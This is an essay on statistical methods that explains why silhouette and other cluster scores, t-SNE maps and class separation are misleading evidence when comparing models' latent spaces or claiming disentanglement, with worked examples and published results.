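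Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists in these methods. Five blamed people's reliance on t-SNE and UMAP on their excellent software, since alternatives are harder to find and run. Two thought people may prefer pictures with clear groups. These are small samples, and most of the reviewed papers come from one field, so the exact rates may not hold for machine learning. Even so, tuning until the classes separate is the selection problem that makes a comparison between two models unfair.

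The ratings are coarse because they depend only on the method, not on its settings or any other evidence in the paper. The outlier rating is also doubtful. It relies on a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, but the fraud example and the theorem show that a map can hide outliers or make them look ordinary. A map may leave a moderately unusual point visibly detached, but it can't show how extreme the point is.

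The advice to judge class separation with PCA needs a similar qualification. PCA doesn't exaggerate gaps, but the two directions of greatest variance may miss the ones that separate the classes. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with ten Gaussian clusters whose centres lie half a radius apart. The clusters merge into a uniform mass in the PCA plot but appear separately in the t-SNE plot. Replacing t-SNE with PCA would therefore remove some false gaps but also hide some real ones. Either plot can suggest where to look, but claims about class separation have to be tested on the latent vectors.

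## Why a higher score in one latent space need not mean better organised classes

Two models' cluster scores may not be comparable, even when a researcher computes them on the latent vectors rather than on the t-SNE maps. Statisticians designed the usual scores to choose between different groupings of the same points, with the distances between those points fixed. When a researcher compares two models, the classes stay the same but the space changes, so the points and distances are no longer fixed.

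Papers routinely compare latent spaces by their cluster scores. *Evaluating Embedding Generalization* (2025) labels number sequences by their mathematical properties, ranks the latent spaces of many language models by silhouette and Davies-Bouldin index, and concludes that larger and more sophisticated models cluster better. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, which compares models trained on single-cell data, rates the "intrinsic quality" of each space by the silhouette of the true cell types. *HypoGeneAgent* (2025), a system for choosing how finely to group cells, justifies the practice by arguing that scores from different datasets and distance functions need no calibration because the silhouette always lies between −1 and 1. This doesn't follow, because a given score can be easier to reach in one space than in another, just as two exams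 marked out of 100 can differ in difficulty.

### The same classes in more dimensions

Suppose a space has d axes and contains two classes, one centred at +1 on the first axis and the other at −1. Every point has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each axis. Only the first axis carries information about the class.

Two points from the same class have an expected squared distance of 2d, because each axis contributes the variance of two noise terms. For two points from different classes it is 2d + 4, because the centres are 2 apart. Putting these typical distances into the silhouette gives

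s ≈ 1 − √(2d / (2d + 4))

The best classifier uses only the sign of the value on the first axis. It is wrong when the noise on that axis exceeds one standard deviation towards the other class, which happens 16% of the time for any value of d.

| Dimensions | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin (lower is better) | Calinski-Harabasz with 1,000 points | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.3 | 501 | 84% |
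| 10 | 0.09 | 3.1 | 101 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 11 | 84% |
| 768 | 0.001 | 28 | 2.3 | 84% |

The approximation is slightly too high in two dimensions, where averaging over individual points gives about 0.27, and it becomes more accurate as d grows. The Davies-Bouldin column assumes a very large sample. All three scores get far worse down the table, although the classes are exactly as distinguishable in the last row as in the first.

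The scores can also be higher for a space whose classes are harder to tell apart. In two dimensions with the class centres at ±0.5, the best classifier is right only 69% of the time, and the silhouette is about 0.1. In 768 dimensions with the centres at ±3, the best classifier is right 99.9% of the time, but the silhouette is only about 0.01.

The silhouette and the classifier's accuracy can disagree because they depend on different noise. If g is the distance between the two class centres and V is the variance within a class, summed over all axes, the silhouette is roughly 1 − √(2V / (2V + g²)). It therefore compares the gap with all the noise in the space, while only noise along the direction that separates the classes affects the classifier. The number of axes also matters less than how much the points vary along them. Silhouettes from two models that both produce vectors of 4,096 numbers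 will not be comparable if one model's vectors vary in thousands of directions and the other's vary mostly in 20.

In *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, Wang and Ye (2024) give a more general version of the result. If the number of points stays fixed and the distances between them become nearly equal as the dimension grows, the silhouette score tends to 0 for any grouping.

Real image features show a related effect. *Dimensionally Reduced Open-World Clustering* (2025) produced many groupings of the CIFAR-10 photographs and checked whether the one with the best silhouette was also the most accurate. When it computed the silhouette in the original feature space, the top-scoring grouping had an accuracy of 76.8%. When it reduced the dimension first, the top-scoring grouping had an accuracy of 94.4%, the highest of all the groupings. So extra dimensions can make the silhouette less informative even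 for comparing groupings within one space, where it is most reliable.

The dimension effect would usually lower larger models' scores, since their vectors tend to have more dimensions. It is therefore unlikely to explain the trend in *Evaluating Embedding Generalization*, where the larger models score higher. But the trend could still reflect how each model distributes its variance, and we can't rule this out from the scores alone.

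### Scores adjusted for comparison across datasets

In *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025) tried to make cluster scores comparable between datasets of different size and dimension. They wanted to find out in which public datasets the class labels match real clusters. They set out four requirements for a comparable score.

1. Sample size: keeping a random half of every class should not change the score.
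2. Distance shift: adding the same constant to every distance should not change it. This requirement deals with dimension, because noise in extra dimensions acts roughly like an added constant, as the previous section showed.
3. Number of classes: two well-separated classes should score about the same as ten. To ensure this, the score is an average (or a minimum or maximum) over pairs of classes.
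4. Common range: the worst possible labelling of any dataset should score 0 and the best should score 1.

By their account, the ordinary silhouette meets two of the four requirements, those on sample size and range, and the Calinski-Harabasz index meets none.

Their adjustment of the Calinski-Harabasz index shows how the repair works. They first drop the factor N − K, which makes the index grow with the sample. Next, they handle the shift with a ratio of exponentials, in which an added constant cancels as it does in t-SNE. With B and W as before, T as the sum of squared distances from all points to the overall centre, and σ as the standard deviation of those squared distances, the index for K classes becomes

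e^(T/Nσ) / e^(W/Nσ) × B / (Nσ(K − 1))

Because T = W + B, this simplifies for two classes to q·e^q, where q = B/(Nσ). The adjusted index therefore depends only on how far apart the class centres are relative to how much the points' squared distances from the overall centre vary.

A logistic curve then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Jeon and colleagues set the steepness of the curve using judgements from 34 people, who had looked at scatterplots of two Gaussian clouds and said whether they saw one cluster or more. With more than two classes, the final score is the average over all pairs of classes.

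To test the adjusted scores, they collected 96 labelled datasets and ran nine tuned clustering algorithms on each. For each dataset, they used the best agreement that any algorithm reached with the labels as an estimate of how well the labels match the clusters. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and that estimate. Adjusted mutual information is NMI corrected for chance.

| Score | Ordinary, agreement by adjusted mutual information | Adjusted | Ordinary, agreement by NMI | Adjusted |
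|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Davies-Bouldin | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Xie-Beni | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Dunn | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Every score improved. Classifiers did worse than most of the ordinary scores, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.55 on the first measure of agreement, because a good classifier can tell classes apart even without a wide gap between them.

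The adjustment also helped within a single dataset. Jeon and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the labels, from none to all, and tested how well each score ranked the resulting versions. The average rank correlation with the correct order was only 0.53 for the ordinary silhouette, but 0.88 for the adjusted one. The Calinski-Harabasz index reached 0.88 with or without the adjustment.

The evidence on dimension, which matters most here, is weaker. Jeon and colleagues separately tested 1,000 pairs of two-dimensional Gaussian clouds, adding up to 98 dimensions of noise, and treated the change in each score as error. Dropping the sample-size factor reduced the error by about 30%, and rescaling the range reduced it by about 55%. The shift correction alone did not reduce the error and sometimes increased it. The silhouette needs no correction for sample size or range, so its adjusted version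 was no more stable across dimensions than the ordinary one.

The example with centres at ±1 suggests why. There, B/N is 1 and σ is √(2d + 4), so the adjusted Calinski-Harabasz index before the logistic step is 0.50 in two dimensions, 0.25 in ten, 0.08 in 100 and 0.03 in 768. This 19-fold drop is much smaller than the 200-fold drop in the ordinary scores. The value of σ grows with d because noise adds a slightly different amount to each squared distance, and those differences build up as dimensions are added. Adding the same constant to every squared distance would not change σ.

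Jeon and colleagues mention comparing latent spaces, such as the layers of a large model, only as a future use of their adjusted scores. Their 96 datasets differ in content as well as in dimension, so the high correlations do not show that an adjusted score would correctly rank two representations of the same prompts. Although dimension still matters with the adjusted Calinski-Harabasz index, it is a better choice than the ordinary silhouette for comparing spaces of different dimension, and it runs about 100 times faster than the adjusted silhouette.

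### Scoring each model in its own space

Wang and Ye study the problem in deep clustering, where a neural network computes a latent space and an algorithm then groups the points. People usually tune these systems by scoring each run's grouping in the latent space that run produced. Even two runs of the same method produce different spaces if the random starting weights or the order of the data differ.

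Take two groupings, P and Q, where P agrees better with the true classes. The scores below are invented.

| | Silhouette in space 1 | Silhouette in space 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping P, from model 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Grouping Q, from model 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

In either space, grouping P scores higher than grouping Q. But if each grouping is scored only in its own model's space, P gets 0.30 and Q gets 0.50, so the worse grouping gets the higher score.

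Wang and Ye prove that a higher score in one latent space need not mean better organised classes, even if the score always ranks groupings correctly within each space. They assume that moving a grouping from one space to another can raise its score by more than any change of grouping within the first space would. Under this assumption, the probability that the better grouping gets the higher score does not approach 1 as the amount of data grows.

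They propose scoring every grouping in every space. The simplest version averages each grouping's scores over all the spaces, as in the last column of the example. A more elaborate version, adaptive clustering evaluation (ACE), first discards spaces in which the points show no sign of separate peaks. It then collects spaces whose scores rank the groupings similarly, keeps the collection with the highest average score, and gives more weight to spaces whose rankings are similar to those of many others.

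They tested this on two deep clustering methods, JULE and DEPICT. JULE ran with 42 combinations of settings on each of eight image datasets of objects, digits and faces, and DEPICT ran with 18 on each of five of those datasets. The table shows each scoring method's rank correlation with NMI, averaged over the datasets, which measures how well the method reproduced the true ranking of the groupings.

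| | Original pixels | Each grouping in its own space | Average over all spaces | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JULE, silhouette | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| JULE, Calinski-Harabasz | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| JULE, Davies-Bouldin | −0.66 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| DEPICT, silhouette | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DEPICT, Calinski-Harabasz | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| DEPICT, Davies-Bouldin | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

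For the silhouette, most of the gain comes from using shared spaces at all, and ACE adds little beyond that. The Davies-Bouldin index performs worse under simple averaging, and for JULE even ACE barely helps. The problem was clearest when choosing the number of groups. On a set of photographs of 41 people, scoring each DEPICT clustering in its own space selected five groups, while ACE with several of the scores selected 40 or 50.

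ACE has its own weakness because it treats the highest-scoring spaces as the most trustworthy. This may be reasonable when comparing runs of one method, but among unrelated models it could just select the spaces with the fewest noisy dimensions.

### What carries over when the labels are fixed

The claims considered here compare two models on the same classes, so there is only one grouping to score. Wang and Ye's remedy, which averages the grouping's scores across both spaces, would give both models the same number. They consider this an advantage because they want to judge groupings, not spaces. This also means the remedy cannot show which of two latent spaces is better organised.

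Their theorem doesn't apply directly either, because it treats the difference between spaces as a nuisance, and here the researcher wants to measure that difference. The researcher can still use its premise that a space can raise or lower every score computed in it for reasons unrelated to how well the groups match the classes. A silhouette of 0.50 in one space and 0.30 in another may reflect tighter classes in the first, fewer noisy dimensions, or both.

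Biologists often merge cell data from several laboratories, then use the silhouette score of known cell types to decide which merging method gives the best latent space. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) examined this practice in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*. In their two-dimensional simulations, spaces that separated the cell types equally well got different scores because the clusters differed in width and in how far apart they were. Other spaces got identical scores although they were organised very differently.

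The same thing happened with real cells. For 24,704 bone marrow cells from two sites, the silhouette of the cell types was nearly the same for unmerged data and for a poor merge. In a lung atlas, it was about as high for a naive merge as for the careful one made by the atlas's creators. It gave the expected order for a breast atlas, where the cell types were well separated and the laboratories differed little. The adjusted Rand index and NMI gave the expected order throughout. Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend that benchmarks stop using the unadjusted silhouette to evaluate merges.

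They expected a particular order because of how they had made the spaces. A good merge also has to remove differences between laboratories, as well as keep cell types apart. When comparing two language models, we have no such known order. Still, their results show that the problem occurs in practice and with fixed labels.

*On metrics for subpopulation detection in single-cell and spatial omics data* also urges caution with the silhouette, because the shapes of classes can vary greatly between spaces, and argues for measures based on each point's nearest neighbours. These measures handle irregular shapes better, but the number of dimensions still affects them. In the example with centres at ±1, about 78% of nearest neighbours belong to the same class in two dimensions, given plenty of data. With 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, the share is only a little over half. K-means also relies on distances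 in the full space, so independent noise can lower its agreement with the labels.

### When training has already raised the score

Some training methods optimise for the same property that a cluster score measures. A contrastive loss with class labels pulls the vectors of same-class inputs together and pushes those of different classes apart, and a clustering loss pulls each vector towards a group centre. A model trained with such a loss will usually have a higher silhouette score than one trained without it, and the difference mostly shows that the training worked.

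A silhouette score computed on training data can be high even when the labels are meaningless. Suppose someone labels 700 prompts "safe" or "unsafe" by tossing a coin, and a model represents each prompt by 768 numbers. Because there are more dimensions than points, there is almost always a linear function that equals +1 on every "safe" prompt and −1 on every "unsafe" one. Its output has a silhouette of 1 on these prompts, although the labels are random. On new prompts with new coin tosses, the silhouette would be close to 0. A comparison of two models therefore needs inputs that were not used with labels to train either model, and that nobody used to choose a layer or setting.

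A higher silhouette on held-out data need not mean that the model has learned more about the classes. In the 768-dimensional example, stretching the first axis by a factor of 10 raises the silhouette from 0.001 to about 0.10, and a factor of 100 raises it to about 0.41. The best classifier is still right 84% of the time, because the stretch multiplies the noise on that axis along with the gap between the classes. A loss that rewards compact classes can produce such a stretch, and because the geometry has really changed, the silhouette will also be higher on new inputs.

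Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025), in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, trained Islander, a network with only three layers that outperformed all the leading methods on the standard metrics for latent spaces of cells. Despite these scores, Islander distorted the biological structure in the data, which limits its use for discovery. The researchers introduced a new metric, scGraph, to help flag such distortions. The eMargin spirals from the first section are a similar case.

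A score that partly measures what the training loss optimises needs a second measure that training did not target. For a model trained to place inputs of the same class close together, the second measure could be a linear probe's accuracy on held-out inputs or performance on a task not used in training.

### Running a fair comparison

Both models should process the same held-out inputs, with the same labels. Prompts that differ in length or wording as well as in class can make every measure misleading. The researcher should also use the same rule to choose the layer in each model, and fix that rule before seeing any scores.

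A paper should state the distance function and any centring or standardising, and give both Euclidean and cosine scores if they favour different models.

Dimension is the hardest part to equalise. *sciCAN* compares six methods whose latent spaces have 20 to 128 dimensions, and uses UMAP to reduce them all to two before computing silhouettes. This equalises the dimension, but UMAP's distortions then affect the scores. Reducing both models' latent spaces to the same number of principal components is safer, but the silhouette depends on how many are kept. In the 768-dimensional example, with enough points for PCA to find the class axis, the silhouette is 0.02 with 50 components and 0.09 with 10.

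In *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance*, Amate, Lounissi and colleagues (2026) compared five reduction methods at three target dimensions, using 1,165 artificial and 20 real datasets. They conclude that the method and the target dimension must both suit the data and the clustering algorithm. A comparison of two models should therefore report scores at several matched dimensions, along with the share of variance each model retains. The adjusted Calinski-Harabasz index is a useful addition, particularly if the models rank the same way at every dimension.

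A claim about a training method needs more than one model per method. If two methods are equally good and each is trained twice with different seeds, the probability that both runs of the new method score higher than both runs of the old one is 1 in 6. With five runs each, the probability that every new run scores higher than every old run is 1 in 252. When only one run per method is available, as is usual for large language models, the result applies to the two models compared and not to the methods used to train them.

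Each score also needs an interval that reflects the choice of inputs. The bootstrap, which draws inputs with replacement, is poorly suited to this. With 100 inputs per class, each drawn input has on average about one other exact copy in its class, at a distance of 0. These copies lower the mean distance within the class by about 1% and raise the silhouette by about 0.01, which would double the score in the 100-dimensional example. It is better to draw many random halves of the inputs without replacement, score both models on each half, and report how much the difference between their scores varies.

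Finally, a linear probe should accompany the score. Probe accuracy also depends on dimension, because the probe has to find the right direction from limited data. A simple probe that learns the two class means from 1,000 inputs and classifies along the line between them would be right about 84% of the time in the two-dimensional example and 77% in the 768-dimensional one. With 100 training inputs, accuracy in the 768-dimensional example falls to 63%. Both models' probes therefore need the same number of training inputs, and it helps to show how accuracy changes as that number grows. If the silhouette rises from one model to the other while probe accuracy stays level at every training size, the classes have become more compact without becoming easier for a linear probe to separate.

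## Why separated classes do not establish disentanglement

A comparison can avoid all the problems described so far: both models process the same held-out inputs, the scores come from latent vectors of matching dimension, and the classes really are further apart in one space than in the other. That space may still not be better disentangled, because rearranging a space's factors can leave its score unchanged, and deleting factors can raise it.

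### Turning the axes

Take pictures that differ only in shape *s* (+1 for a disc, −1 for a square) and colour *c* (+1 for blue, −1 for red). A model places each picture at the point (*s*, *c*), so each axis carries one factor. Turning this space by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

u = (s − c) / √2 and v = (s + c) / √2

| Picture | Original coordinates | After turning |
|---|---|---|
| Blue disc | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
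| Red disc | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Red square | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

A rotation doesn't change Euclidean distances, so blue and red discs are 2 apart in both versions, and blue discs and red squares are 2.83 apart in both. t-SNE uses only the distances between latent points, so it draws the same map for both versions if it starts from the same positions. With many pictures at each corner, the silhouette for shape is 0.59 before and after the rotation. The other cluster scores also stay the same, as does cosine distance, because a rotation about the origin preserves lengths and angles. Even a linear probe does equally well, since its flat boundary can rotate with the space.

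However, the first coordinate no longer indicates only the shape. Each coordinate now has a correlation of 0.71, positive or negative, with both shape and colour. A picture with u = 0 could be either a blue disc or a red square, and the best guess of either shape or colour from u alone is right for three-quarters of the pictures.

A random rotation of a space with 1,000 axes would spread every factor over all of them, but it would not change the distances between points, so a t-SNE map or cluster score based on those distances would stay the same. If disentanglement requires each factor to have its own axis, then such a map or score can't be evidence for it.

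Khosla and Williams (2023) raise the same issue in *Soft Matching Distance* for measures of similarity between networks. Several popular measures ignore rotations, although a rotation changes what each unit responds to. Their alternative pairs the units of one network with those of the other and averages the correlations between paired units. For the two versions above, the best pairing gives an average correlation of 0.71, while the two would be identical under a measure that ignores rotations. Khosla and Williams also found that the responses of individual units match across networks more often than expected by chance, even in deep layers. So the axes of real networks are not entirely arbitrary, and a method that ignores them may miss some of the networks' structure.

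### Definitions that allow any direction

The rotation argument doesn't apply to a definition that doesn't mention axes. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) give such a definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. They start from changes in the world that affect one property and leave the others unchanged. In their example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which is affected by only one of these kinds of change. The subspaces can have any number of dimensions and need not line up with the coordinate axes.

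By this definition, the rotated space is as disentangled as the original, because shape is (u + v)/√2 and colour is (v − u)/√2, which are perpendicular directions. Anyone who looks for directions in a language model rather than single units can accept the rotation argument and still maintain that the space is disentangled.

A map is poor evidence for this weaker claim because its colours show only one factor. If we exchange the vectors of the red squares with those of the blue squares, the four corners of the original square are still occupied and every vector still belongs to the same shape. The map coloured by shape and the silhouette for shape therefore do not change. But colour is now stored as in model B from the first section, so no direction in the space represents it.

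Shuffling the vectors at random among the discs, and separately among the squares, leaves them with no information about colour, position or any other property except shape. The map coloured by shape still looks exactly the same. This argument doesn't depend on axes or directions, so it applies to every definition of disentanglement that involves more than one factor.

Colouring the map a second time, by the colour factor, would reveal the exchange. This improves on a single colouring, but it requires labels for each factor, and an author with those labels can test the factors directly on the latent vectors.

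### What the impossibility theorem adds

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about learning without labels. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more independent factors with a probability density. Then infinitely many one-to-one functions f have both of these properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
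- Almost everywhere, changing any single factor zⱼ changes every coordinate of f(z).

For two Gaussian factors with equal variance, a 45-degree rotation is such a function, because it leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem also holds for distributions without this symmetry, such as factors distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. For uniform factors, you can convert each one to the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the resulting point by 45 degrees, and convert back. This takes the point (0.5, 0.9) to (0.18, 0.82). Raising only the first factor, from 0.5 to 0.9, moves the result to (0.50, 0.97), so both coordinates change.

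A method that learns without labels learns only from the data, and the same data could have come from the factors z or the transformed factors f(z). If its representation is disentangled with respect to one set, it is entangled with respect to the other, and the data don't determine which set is the true one.

The theorem covers cases that the rotation argument does not. A rotation can change statistics that depend on the axes, such as the correlation between coordinates. But in the theorem, z and f(z) have the same distribution, so any statistic computed from the points alone, such as the silhouette score of k-means clusters, has the same expected value for both. For the same reason, a reader can't tell them apart from an uncoloured t-SNE map.

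Class labels add information that the theorem excludes, but labels for one factor do not rule out entanglement among the others. If the labels give one of ten independent factors, a suitable f can leave that factor unchanged and mix the other nine without changing the distribution of the labelled data.

The theorem doesn't show that any particular model is entangled. Locatello and colleagues say that learning disentangled factors may still be possible in practice, because real data have structure that a model's built-in assumptions can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally settle on the true factors rather than a mixture of them. But the theorem does rule out confirming from the points alone that a model has done so.

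### Deleting factors raises the score

In the arguments so far, mixing the factors leaves the score unchanged. Losing factors can also directly raise the score. Suppose ten independent factors each take the value +1 or −1 on their own axis, and one of them is the class. This space is disentangled by construction.

Two points from the same class differ on about half of the other nine axes, and each difference adds 4 to their squared distance. The squared distance therefore averages 18, compared with 22 for points from different classes. These averages are close, so the silhouette is low. The table shows the effect of shrinking or removing the nine other factors.

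| Space | Silhouette for the class | Other factors still present |
|---|---|---|
| All ten factors at full size | 0.10 | 9 |
| Five of the others deleted | 0.22 | 4 |
| Eight of the others deleted | 0.59 | 1 |
| All nine others shrunk tenfold | 0.80 | 9, but faint |
| All nine others deleted | 1 | 0 |

The space that has lost nine of its ten factors gets the top score. Shrinking the factors does not delete them, and a probe could still read them from perfectly precise vectors. But with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, a probe would read each shrunken factor correctly only 84% of the time, compared with almost always for a full-sized one.

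The last space is perfectly disentangled, but only trivially, because its single axis carries just one factor. Bengio and colleagues wanted disentangling to discard as little information as practical, and a space that keeps one factor out of ten mostly fails by that standard.

Random noise lowers the silhouette score in much the same way as other factors do, so the example doesn't show that a low score is a good sign.

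*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives an example with real images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. If one groups them into two classes of five kinds each and trains a classifier that maps each class to a single point, the silhouette score for the two classes is 1, but the latent space does not distinguish the five kinds within a class. Any classifier that predicts the kind from these vectors can be right for only one kind in each class, or 20% of the photographs.

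### Separation and transfer in image classifiers

Only experiments can show whether trained networks make this trade. In 2019, Frosst and colleagues found an early sign that separating classes as much as possible is not always best. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded image classifiers for mixing the classes in their hidden layers, while the ordinary loss still separated them at the output. Average test accuracy rose from 98.8% to 99.2% on handwritten digits, from 90.3% to 91.1% on pictures of clothing, and from 89.7% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10.

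These gains are small, but they would be surprising if separation were always good. Frosst and colleagues suggest that mixing encourages the hidden layers to represent features that several classes share. They saw similar mixing in an ordinary classifier trained without the extra term. In its last block of layers, the classes first moved apart and then mixed again in every layer except the final one.

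Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested the trade-off more directly. They trained the same network, ResNet-50, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with nine different losses, eight times each. They measured class separation in the last hidden layer as

R² = 1 − (mean cosine distance within classes) / (mean cosine distance between all points)

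In the ten-factor example, this index is 0.10 for the full space, 0.92 when the other factors shrink tenfold and 1 when they disappear. To find out what else the features contained, Kornblith and colleagues froze each network and trained linear classifiers on its features for eight other image datasets. The table shows results for four of the losses and three of the datasets.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Food | Cars | Pets |
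|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (the standard loss) | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Across all nine losses, class separation and average accuracy on the new collections had a rank correlation of −0.93. The standard loss separated the ImageNet classes least and gave the most transferable features.

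The losses differ in other ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 increased class separation (R²) from 0.63 to 0.77 and left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but accuracy on cars fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. Someone choosing between these two networks by class separation would pick the one whose features are less useful for classifying cars.

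However, when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new dataset, the differences nearly vanished, with average accuracy between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses. The losses had mainly changed the last few layers, and retraining can undo those changes. The experiments also cover only supervised image classifiers of moderate size. Transfer accuracy is not itself a measure of disentanglement, but it does show that factors other than the class became harder to read, so a space with better separated classes need not be better disentangled.

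In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine when training on some classes helps to separate others. They analyse a wide two-layer network after one step of training on two classes. This step makes the features depend strongly on the direction in input space that separates those two classes. If two new classes fall on opposite sides of the boundary between the training classes, the features separate them better the further they lie from it. If both fall on the same side, the features separate them worse.

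By the same reasoning, a model trained to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones might push fraud prompts and weapons prompts closer together, since both are unsafe. The theory covers only a very simple network, but Yoo and colleagues also ran experiments on standard image datasets and found that adding related training classes improved the clustering of new classes, while adding dissimilar ones did not.

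### Neural collapse

Long training can take class separation to an extreme. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, continued to train image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They called what happened "neural collapse", and it has four parts:

1. The vectors of each class shrink towards their mean.
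2. The class means move to equal distances from one another, as far apart as possible.
3. The weights of the final classifier line up with the class means.
4. The network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

In the limit, the vectors of the training images would encode only the class. Even the similarities between classes would disappear, so cars would be as far from trucks as from dogs.

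In practice, the collapse is mostly confined to the training data. Hui and colleagues measured the spread within classes for several networks and image datasets, and it never became negligible on test images. They also trained networks on two broad classes, such as animals and vehicles, saved copies at several stages, and retrained each copy to recognise the individual kinds of animal and vehicle. The more collapsed copies were less accurate after retraining, but they had also trained for longer before being saved, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of collapse from that of longer training.

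Losses that pull same-class inputs together can produce a similar result. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that minimising the supervised contrastive loss often maps every input of a class to one point, which removes variation that other tasks may need. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) shows that some minima of this loss keep the inputs within each class spread out, so the loss doesn't force a collapse. But in its analysis of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, networks learn subclass features early and later unlearn them.

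Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, observed a similar sequence in small transformers. In their simplest experiment, each input has one of two colours and one of four shapes, and the network must predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels don't indicate that red circles and red squares have anything in common. Yet after 30 passes through the data, the similarity between two inputs closely followed the number of factors they shared. After 10,000 passes, most of this structure had faded in the larger networks, and the eight labels were almost equally far apart.

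This end state separates the classes perfectly but arranges the factors poorly. When eight points are all equally far apart, the step from a red circle to a blue circle is perpendicular to the step from a red square to a blue square. A linear probe trained on all the shapes could still separate red from blue, since a flat boundary can divide such points into any two groups. But a probe trained only on circles would do no better than chance on squares. In the earlier arrangement, the two steps are parallel, so a probe trained only on circles would also work on squares.

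Zhao and colleagues caution that their networks saw the same data thousands of times, whereas language models usually see most of their data once. Earlier layers could also keep the structure after it fades near the output.

Training on class labels doesn't always erase the other factors. Reizinger, Bizeul and Juhos (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, an ordinary classifier recovers the underlying factors up to a linear transformation. They confirmed this in simulations and on a standard disentanglement benchmark, and could also read stand-ins for such factors linearly from ImageNet classifiers. A linear transformation can still mix the factors on every axis, as in model C from the first section. But because a classifier may retain much more than its labels, class separation alone doesn't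 show whether the other factors survived.

### Language models do not collapse

Abrahao (2026) argues in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the spread remaining within a language model's classes is stored information rather than a defect, which would mean that strong separation isn't the natural goal of training. He grouped the hidden states of 14 language models by the token (word or word fragment) that came next, and used k-means to sort the tokens into ten categories. In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance lay among hidden states with the same next token, and 4% to 12% lay between categories. Making a model up to 100 times larger didn't consistently change these shares.

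The right word depends on context even when the category is known. Abrahao proves that, for categories of two tokens, the spread within a category has a lower bound that rises with how much information the context gives about which token comes next. Across four models, the spread between a category's tokens was larger where context mattered more, with a correlation of 0.76 after controlling for the category's size and frequency.

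The share of variance between categories also doesn't track how good a model is. In the Pythia models, whose developers published versions from throughout training, this share peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5% to 7% by the middle of training. It then partly recovered in four of six sizes, while prediction improved throughout training. A researcher who chose among these versions by how well they separate categories would often pick one from very early in training.

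GPT-2 XL was the one exception among the 14 models. It had 28% of its variance between categories, by far the largest share, and the best separated categories on a standard measure. Abrahao treats it as a degenerate case because its category centres lie almost on a single line.

### What class separation is good evidence for

Class separation is still useful evidence for properties that depend on distances between classes, such as how well nearest-centroid classification works. This method assigns a new input to the class with the closest mean. The mean squared distance from a point to the members of a class equals its squared distance to the class mean plus the spread of the class. If the classes are equally spread out, a point with a smaller mean squared distance to its own class than to any other is also closest to its own class's mean, so it is classified correctly.

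The silhouette uses ordinary distances, so the match is not exact, but a high score allows few errors. No point can score above 1, so with a mean silhouette of 0.9, at most 10% of points can score 0 or below. A low score is much weaker evidence, since nearest-centroid classification would also work almost perfectly on the two clouds in 2,000 dimensions described earlier.

Class separation also helps when a new classifier has to learn the same classes from limited data. Kornblith and colleagues discarded each network's final classifier and trained a new one for the 1,000 ImageNet classes on 40,000 images, and the networks with greater class separation did better. The same effect may explain why slightly more separation did not hurt the results for pets in the table above, since 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Class separation is therefore a relevant measure if a model only has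 to distinguish the classes it was trained on.

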